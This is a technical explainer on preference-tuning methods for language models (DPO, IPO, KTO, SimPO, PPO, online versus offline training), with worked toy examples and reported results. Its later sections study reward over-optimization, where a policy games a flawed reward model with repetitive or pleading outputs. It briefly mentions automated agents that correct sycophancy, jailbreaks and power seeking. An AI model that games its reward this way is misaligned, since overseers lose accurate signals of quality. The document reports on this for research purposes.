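Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses overconfidence. If every judge prefers Canberra, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes Sydney's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this partly to the lack of a reward model, which would limit how extreme the scores become. IPO uses the loss (gap − 1/(2τ))², where τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.25, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2 and rises on both sides, so the target is odds of 4.9 to 1 even when judges are unanimous. The loss is derived from maximizing the chance of beating another response, minus a KL penalty, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech,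 and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO avoided overfitting in a small synthetic experiment where DPO was prone to it.

The fixed target has a drawback, which follows from a decomposition in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). IPO's target is the reference model's log odds plus a constant, and a small constant may not overcome the reference model's preference for the rejected response. With τ = 2, the constant is only 0.25, and the best policy would still favor Sydney over Canberra by about 1.2 to 1. IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, it controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not each probability, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

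Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. These labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons. For a good response, with the default weights, the loss is 1 − σ(β × (log ratio − z₀)), where the log ratio is log(policy/reference) and z₀ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference. For a bad response, the sign inside σ is flipped. The curve comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. It flattens at both ends, so a response that the policy already treats as extremely good or bad has almost no effect on training, whatever its label. This protects the policy from wrong labels, which DPO weights most heavily. However, KTO may also ignore correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn.

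Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that because the finished model generates text without a reference model, training should judge responses by the policy's probabilities alone. After DPO, the policy gave the winner a higher average log probability per token than the loser in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO uses this average, times β, as the reward, and requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a margin γ. If the log probabilities were summed instead of averaged, a response of 100 tokens at −1 each would score below one of 50 less likely tokens at −1.5 each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that leaving out the reference model saves 70–140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, but says SimPO may be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. Meng and colleagues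 found that the KL divergence stayed low, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data.

Amini and colleagues introduced a further variant that uses the strength of each preference. It subtracts from β × gap an offset that grows with the difference in quality between the two responses, much like the margin in Llama 2's reward model loss. When they trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000 pairs to write positive film reviews, the version with offsets produced all the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence.

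### How the variants compare

Meng and colleagues tested the methods on two versions of Mistral-7B. For the base version, they ran SFT and then trained on the UltraFeedback pairs. For the chat version, the model generated five responses to each prompt, and they used a small reward model to pick the best and worst. The figures are win rates in percent, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length, while Arena-Hard compares them with an older GPT-4's.

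| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Chat: AlpacaEval 2 | Chat: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO leads in every column, although another variant, CPO, scored 22.6% on the last test. The methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark.

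KTO does worse than DPO in three of the four columns, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Mistral-based model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. Training with KTO on only one response from each pair gave 50.0%. SimPO and KTO each did well in the paper that introduced it, where its inventors chose the tests and settings. Meng and colleagues stress that all these methods need careful tuning, so a developer should probably try two or three on their own data before trusting a ranking.

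Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that the answer most judges prefer doesn't always become the most likely one under DPO. If only 55% of judges chose Canberra, the ideal odds of Canberra over Sydney at β = 1 would be 2/3 × 55/45 = 0.81, so Sydney would remain more likely. The ideal policy from reinforcement learning has the same property, because it starts from the same reference probabilities. Lowering β gives the majority's preference more weight.

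### Cost, stability and quality against reinforcement learning

DPO takes much less compute than PPO. It needs two models instead of four and generates no responses during training, and a developer can compute the reference model's log probabilities once, before training.

DPO still needs a sensible starting model. When Ethayarajh and colleagues ran it on Llama models without SFT first, the models rambled and invented entire conversations. KTO, also without SFT, kept responses at roughly their original length.

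Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. At any given KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarized news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

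These results made DPO popular, but the PPO baseline was not always strong. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but couldn't find a setting in which it beat its own base model. They used the best of 128 samples as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO performed about as well. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites later studies in which PPO did better than DPO when the preference data lacked variety.

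An experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues suggests that DPO's exact derivation may matter less than it seems. They applied PPO's clipped loss to a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. This method matched DPO on every model they tried except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it performed much worse. It was also sensitive to its settings.

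### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

Reinforcement learning has another advantage that doesn't depend on the loss. It samples from the current policy, so the reward model scores the policy's new responses. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing from the reference model. When the pairs come from another model, they first run SFT on the preferred responses so that the reference model is likely to write similar ones.

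Theorists describe the problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represents the responses that matter. Raheja and Pochhi report that DPO and IPO need data covering whatever any policy might write, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy writes. Training on fixed pairs doesn't directly correct a response that appears in none of them, such as the quiz question in the displacement example. The coverage requirements are for a worst-case guarantee, and a network that generalizes well can succeed with less coverage.

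HyPO, a hybrid method, keeps the fixed pairs but estimates the KL divergence on fresh samples, which need no labels. In the toy example, 80% of the samples from the bad policy would be quiz questions. Adding the KL divergence with a weight of 1 gives a total loss of 0.44 for the bad policy and 0.33 for the good one, so minimizing the loss now favors the good policy.

The other option is to sample and label new pairs as the policy changes, an approach called online or iterative DPO. Suppose the reference model gives a very good response a probability of 0.001. About one random pair in 500 then compares it with a different response. If early training raises its probability to 0.1, about 18% of new pairs do, so each new batch contains far more information about it.

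Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this improvement compounds once a batch is large enough. Each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, and samples from the updated policy make the next update more accurate. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one, and let ε be the remaining error. Leaving out constants, on-policy DPO needs about C × log(1/ε) comparisons, while any method that uses only samples from the starting policy needs at least C/ε² in the worst case. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the number of comparisons for on-policy DPO and multiplies the worst-case minimum for fixed data by 100.

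The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, accurate labels and a policy much simpler than a neural network, so it gives no reason to expect a factor of 100 in practice. But Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO beat the fixed-data version on practical tasks and kept improving from round to round. They also prove that a carefully chosen mixture of samples can reach the target in two rounds, which would suit developers who can't collect labels continuously.

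The choice of samples can also change the ideal policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows this for IPO, whose ideal policy depends separately on the preferences, the reference model and how developers sample the responses. Judges in the toy example choose "Sydney" over another quiz question 73% of the time but over "Canberra" only 12% of the time. IPO therefore treats "Sydney" as a good answer if most of the other responses are quiz questions, and as a bad one if most of them are "Canberra".

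DPO saves less computation when it uses fresh pairs, because the policy has to write responses during training and a judge, usually an AI model or a reward model, has to label them. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI judge's verdicts can cause overfitting. Training on fresh pairs looks much like reinforcement learning with a different loss, and a developer might choose between the two based on which training system they already have working.

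### What recent open models use

Open recipes from 2025 and 2026 use both approaches. For Olmo 3, as for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute runs DPO on fixed pairs after SFT and before reinforcement learning. It credits DPO with the 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model's gains in mathematics and coding.

Several later recipes, including those for Rufus-Air, Nemotron 3.5 Super and DeepSeek-V4, use reinforcement learning instead to train on judgments of quality. Their developers also train on tasks with checkable answers, so they already have the software and hardware to sample from a large policy and score the results. RLHF is therefore probably a smaller extra expense for them than it was for the academic teams who adopted DPO in 2023. The recipes differ in models, data and the order of stages, so their final scores can't show which method is better.

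## How the two losses differ in gradient, goal and results

The gradients of SFT and preference tuning differ only in where the text comes from and what number the training program multiplies each text's gradient by.

### The gradients side by side

For a response y, write G(y) for the gradient of its log probability, summed over its tokens. Apart from dividing by the number of tokens, a step on the autoregressive loss moves the parameters along

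average of G(y), over the responses in a dataset

and a step of reinforcement learning moves them along

average of A(y) × G(y), over the policy's own samples

where A(y) is the advantage. SFT gives every response a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning the weight depends on the score, and a negative weight makes the sampled response less likely.

Rejection sampling, in which developers run SFT on the best of the model's own samples, is intermediate between the two losses. The text comes from the model, but a response gets a weight of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The toy model gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.2. A model that perfectly imitated the best of four samples would raise this to 0.59, and one that imitated the best of 16 would raise it to 0.97. DPO has the opposite combination, with fixed text and negative weights for rejected responses.

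Suppose each whole response in the toy model has its own logit. The table shows the average push on each logit from a demonstration that reads "It's Canberra", from keeping only the model's own samples of "It's Canberra", and from reinforcement learning with scores of 2, 0 and −1.

| Response | Probability | SFT on a demonstration | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
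| It's Canberra | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.16 | +0.36 |
| It's Sydney | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Good question | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

Rejection sampling gives the same pushes as SFT multiplied by 0.2, the model's chance of sampling "It's Canberra". When only one response is acceptable, filtering the model's own samples trains it in the same direction as a demonstration, but more slowly. Both methods push "It's Sydney" down hardest because it is the most likely alternative, while reinforcement learning pushes "Good question" down hardest because it has the lowest score.

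Negative weights matter less than they seem to, because the baseline that produces them doesn't change the average gradient. If "It's Canberra" scored 1 and the other responses 0, the advantages would be 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, and the average gradient would be exactly the same as in rejection sampling.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about SPIN, which treats a demonstration as the winner and the model's own sample as the loser. In a simplified version of SPIN, the average gradient is the same as in SFT, because pushing all of the model's samples down equally has no net effect. Sampling from the model helps only if something distinguishes its good responses from its bad ones.

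Reinforcement learning also can't promote a response the policy never generates. If "It's Canberra" had a probability of one in a million, a demonstration would push its logit up by almost 1, while the average push from reinforcement learning would be about 0.000002. This is a good reason to run SFT first.

### Copying a distribution or reweighting one

Training on the autoregressive loss minimizes KL(data ‖ model), or forward KL. Training on the RLHF objective minimizes KL(policy ‖ target), or reverse KL, where the target is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Forward KL is large when the model assigns low probability to text in the data, while reverse KL is large when the policy often generates text that has low probability under the target.

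If the model can represent the desired distribution exactly, both divergences reach zero there. The direction of the divergence matters when the model can't represent it exactly. Suppose a greeting should be "Good morning" or "Buenos días" equally often, and almost never a mixture of the two, but the model has to choose the second word without taking the first into account. The table gives the best distribution the model can reach under each divergence.

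| Greeting | Desired | Best under forward KL | Best under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Buenos días | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Good días | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Buenos morning | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Under forward KL, the model has to cover both greetings, so it picks each word half the time, and half of its greetings are nonsense. Under reverse KL, it almost always uses the same greeting. Either one would do equally well, and which one it uses depends on where training starts.

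Real language models take earlier words into account, so they can learn both greetings. They are limited in other ways, for example because they lack information that the people who wrote the data had, and the same pressures apply there. The direction of the KL divergence is only one reason RLHF narrows a model's output. Another is that the target is itself narrower than the reference model, because some responses earn higher rewards than others, so even a policy that matched the target perfectly would produce less varied output than the reference model.

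### Less varied responses

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough early measurements in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and follow general instructions. They measured variety by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and comparing how many different word sequences the responses contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often their sentences contradicted one another.

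Compared with SFT, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to a single prompt. It also made responses to different prompts more alike on some measures, though this effect was smaller. But with GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models did better than the SFT models on prompts like those in training and on different ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generalization and variety.

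The direction of the KL penalty seems to contribute to the reduced variety, since the standard version penalizes the policy only slightly when it stops producing old responses. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which DPO and PPO with a forward KL penalty produced more varied but lower-quality output. Its own method adds a reward for trying different tokens in the same context, and it reports more variety at about the same quality.

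Judges may add to the problem. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that people prefer familiar-sounding text and that preference tuning amplifies this bias, which could have a large effect even if it is small. Suppose two wordings are equally good, but the reference model makes one twice as likely as the other, and familiarity raises the likelier wording's score by 0.07. Judges would choose that wording only 52% of the time. With a β of 0.05, which Kirk and colleagues used for their summarization models, the ideal policy would use it eight times as often as the other.

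Judges may not always have this bias. The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments showed no preference for summaries with higher log probabilities, but they liked longer summaries, which may have hidden such a preference.

RLHF causes only part of the variety lost in fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished responses, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A developer who measures only one could blame the wrong training stage.

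### Poorer calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. The autoregressive loss encourages calibration. Suppose a model is trained on many questions that it can't tell apart, each with two candidate answers. If the more plausible answer is right 70% of the time, and the training text always contains the right answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives the more plausible answer a probability of 0.7.

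Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The plausible answer then earns 0.7 on average and the other earns 0.3, so always giving the plausible answer maximizes the average reward. The KL penalty only moderates the shift toward that answer. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the plausible answer's odds by e⁴ and gives it a probability of 0.99, even though it is right only 70% of the time.

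The policy gets more answers right than before, since sampling at the original probabilities would have been right only 58% of the time. But its probabilities become a worse guide to when to trust it. OpenAI's multiple-choice plots for GPT-4 fit this account, as they show that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the pattern more generally, saying that RLHF skews the distribution towards answers that were already likely. It says only that RLHF models "may" lose their calibration, and multiple-choice plots for one model and a general argument support little more than that.

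### The summarization and InstructGPT results

Results from OpenAI persuaded many developers to accept these drawbacks. In its 2020 summarization experiments, people preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. The figure for a supervised model ten times as large was 43%. The tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still.

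Part of the gain came from the tuned models learning to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the tuned and supervised models. After Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the larger tuned model still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than without the control.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and the larger tuned model got a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The tuned models did better on accuracy, coherence and coverage, with the biggest improvement in coverage, where extra length helps most. Some of what they learned also carried over from Reddit to news articles. Without having trained on news summaries, the larger tuned model nearly matched a T5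 model that had, when both wrote at similar lengths.

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that result includes the effect of SFT, which the original GPT-3 lacked. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat the original GPT-3 85% of the time and the SFT model about 73% of the time. The SFT model therefore falls between the two, and preference tuning added substantially to the gains from SFT.

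Neither project isolates the effect of the loss. The tuned models started from the supervised ones, then trained on their own samples and benefited from tens of thousands of human judgments that the supervised models never received. Stiennon and colleagues never spent the same amount on better demonstrations, so their results show that the whole procedure works but not which part is responsible.

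### Holding the human judgments fixed

Swamy and colleagues removed the difference in information between offline and online training by using the same Reddit comparisons for both. Both versions trained Pythia models with DPO. In the offline version, they trained the policy directly on the comparisons. In the online version, they used the comparisons to train a reward model, drew 25 samples per prompt from the policy, and made a new pair from the samples with the highest and lowest scores.

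The online version won more often with GPT-4o as the judge, even though both started from the same SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training without any new human judgments also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

This is surprising, because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same best solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum. They then tested several explanations for the gap:

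- Better control of the distance from the reference model can't explain all of it, because both versions used the same form of regularization.
- If extra samples simply made the optimization easier, more prompts should have helped. Nearly tripling the amount of online data barely changed the win rate.
- The reward model might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from the SFT model.
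- Reward models did generalize better than policies used as reward models. They were also more accurate on comparisons like those in training, so this finding itself needs an explanation.

They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under that rule. Offline training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple standard of quality. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of many samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

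This is plausible, but the experiments suggest that fresh samples matter more than Swamy and colleagues claim. When the original pairs came from the SFT model, scoring more of that model's samples with a reward model did no better than offline DPO. Scoring samples from the policy that DPO had already changed did do better. A reward model may contain no new information, but it can apply the old information to responses the policy has only recently started to write.

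### What training on the model's own samples changes

The other recent experiments mostly use rewards for correct answers instead of preferences. Because a program can check any answer, these experiments make it easier to separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the loss, but their results may not carry over to judgments of style or helpfulness.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied what models forget when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with both SFT and GRPO, using dozens of settings for each. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models had lost almost nothing on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

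On the science questions, they also tried the other two combinations of text and weights:

| Method | Source of the text | Negative weights | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own samples | Yes | Less |
| Reinforcement on correct samples only | The model's own samples | No | Less |
| SimPO | Fixed text from elsewhere | Yes | More |
| SFT | Fixed text from elsewhere | No | More |

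Reinforcing only the correct samples, a form of rejection sampling, behaved much like GRPO. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the negative weights, as we would expect from the gradients.

When a question has several right answers, training a model on its own correct samples can change it less than training it on demonstrations. Suppose a model gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.18, "Canberra is the capital" 0.02 and wrong answers 0.8. If it trains on its own correct samples until it is always right, it will keep the two wordings in their original ratio of 9 to 1, and its KL divergence from the starting model will be 1.61. If it instead trains on demonstrations that always use the longer wording, it will end up equally accurate, but the divergence will be 3.91. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods with right-or-wrong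 rewards find the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

They found that the divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. In a small network trained to recognize digits, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%, so the often-quoted 96% overstates the relationship there.

In the digit experiment, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest change in the network's predictions, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's results. The forgetting therefore comes from demonstrations that require unnecessary changes, not from SFT itself.

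Training data also explains much of the difference in how well models generalize. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, whether the solutions came from a stronger model or from the model that GRPO had trained.

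But GRPO had trained on eight attempts at each problem. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, its scores on the other tasks came close to GRPO's. After they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, SFT matched GRPO, even though it was learning to imitate the incorrect solutions too. These probably helped because many contained useful steps before the mistake. So SFT generalized as well as GRPO without being trained to make wrong answers less likely.

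SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the stronger model did better than GRPO. Producing most of that data requires running GRPO first, so this method doesn't save the compute of reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also reports that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when its examples had varied prompts and included written reasoning.

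### A case where the objective mattered

One recent experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise and test training methods to correct unwanted behavior in small models. To separate the objective from the data, they restricted what the agents could use to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. Sycophancy is the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the best method achieved, combined across several benchmarks.

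| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| SFT on existing public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data they could build, including the model's own responses | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

SFT did no better when its data could be built freely, while adding the KL term roughly quadrupled the score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. They ran each condition only once, on one model and one kind of failure, and present the work as a case study.

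The experiment provides little evidence about preference tuning, because the KL condition used no comparisons or rewards. The KL term trains the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, which is a form of self-distillation. The frozen copy is the teacher and may, for example, answer a question without the user's pressure. The remaining gain came mainly from changing the teacher's internal activations to improve it.

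The claim that SFT can't express what the KL term does also seems too strong. If the KL divergence is averaged over the teacher's probabilities, SFT on many responses sampled from that teacher has the same average gradient. The KL term gives the model the teacher's probability for every possible token, while SFT gives it one sampled token at a time, so the model can learn much faster with the KL term. This helps when each run has only 30 minutes on one GPU, as these did, but the advantage may shrink with more data and time.

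The agents' unrestricted choices are more relevant. For two other failures, jailbreaks and overconfident answers, the agents started with SFT and switched to preference optimization when it worked better. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. This suggests comparisons are useful for some kinds of behavior, though the agents could also change the data at the same time.

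### Which difference explains the gains

The extra information in comparisons is the most convincing explanation for the large gains in the OpenAI experiments. The supervised models were trained only on demonstrations, and the SPIN result shows that sampling from a model can't supply that information by itself. Applying the information to fresh samples brings a further gain, as it did for Swamy and colleagues, and helps the model keep its other skills.

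The evidence that the loss itself matters is weaker. With correctness rewards, rejection sampling behaved much like GRPO, and SFT generalized as well as GRPO when SFT had comparable data. A learned reward model gives finer scores than right or wrong, so negative weights and differences in score could matter more for preferences than these experiments suggest. A team could test this by using the same number of labeler hours to collect demonstrations and comparisons, then using the comparisons for both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. None of the preference experiments described here does all of this.

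## When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Preference tuning relies on a reward model that only approximates what people prefer. The reward model scores some responses too highly, and training makes those responses more likely. Over-optimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

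Suppose the toy model can also give a fourth response, with probability 0.0001, that repeats "Canberra" fifty times. No judge has compared a response like this. The reward model has learned to score responses containing "Canberra" highly, so it gives this one 10, although a score of −3 would match what judges would think of it. The other scores, 2, 0 and −1, are correct. The table shows the ideal policy as the KL penalty weakens.

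| | Canberra | Sydney | Good question | Canberra × 50 | Reward model's average score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 5.72 | −0.86 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.9998 | 10.00 | −3.00 |

Tuning helps at β = 2, but at β = 1 half the responses are the repeated word. The policy is then worse than the reference model, even though its score has risen to 5.72. A developer who watched only the score would think the last row was best.

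Reinforcement learning has to sample the bad response before it can make it more likely, but training will probably sample it even though it is rare. A run with as many samples as InstructGPT's, about 256,000, would draw a response this rare about 26 times.

### How far labelers agreed with the score

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. They then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

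Small changes to the penalty moved the policy a long way. Training against this reward model with β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model. The paper also prints samples from a policy about 250 nats away. That policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of unrelated posts share the misspelled verb, a row of question marks and a closing plea for help, but they still convey roughly what each post was about.

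The pleas may come from a specific error in the reward model. The researchers took posters' summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher than the altered one only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

Scores that aren't learned can fail this way too. ROUGE is an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of many samples by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

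### Gao and colleagues' curves

Human judgments cost too much to trace this rise and fall in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

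They optimized in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Both curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in the average gold score over the initial policy. α determines how quickly R rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit, so they describe the data but don't explain it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

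For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The gain there is α²/(4β) = 1, and the divergence is 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 samples. The table assumes that the proxy's own score rises in a straight line, by 1.2 for each unit of d, because Gao and colleagues found that its growth is roughly linear.

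| n | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes early, with the best of 16 samples already reaching 90% of the maximum. After the peak, the gain falls gradually. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 nats.

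The team chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point, so the safe divergence differs between the two methods. Their results looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

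Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while one pass through 8,000 different ones did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes, so their results are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

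The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so a gold model is evidently an imperfect substitute for a person.

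### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for noise. A response that scores one point higher then has an expected quality 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points higher. Picking high-scoring responses therefore raises quality by less than it raises the score, but a higher score still means better quality on average.

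Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure causes most of the fall in their experiments, while noise mainly makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score at first.

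Because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, their design can't show what happens when people choose the worse response. The next section covers that case.

### How many comparisons it takes

In the newest test of this design, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

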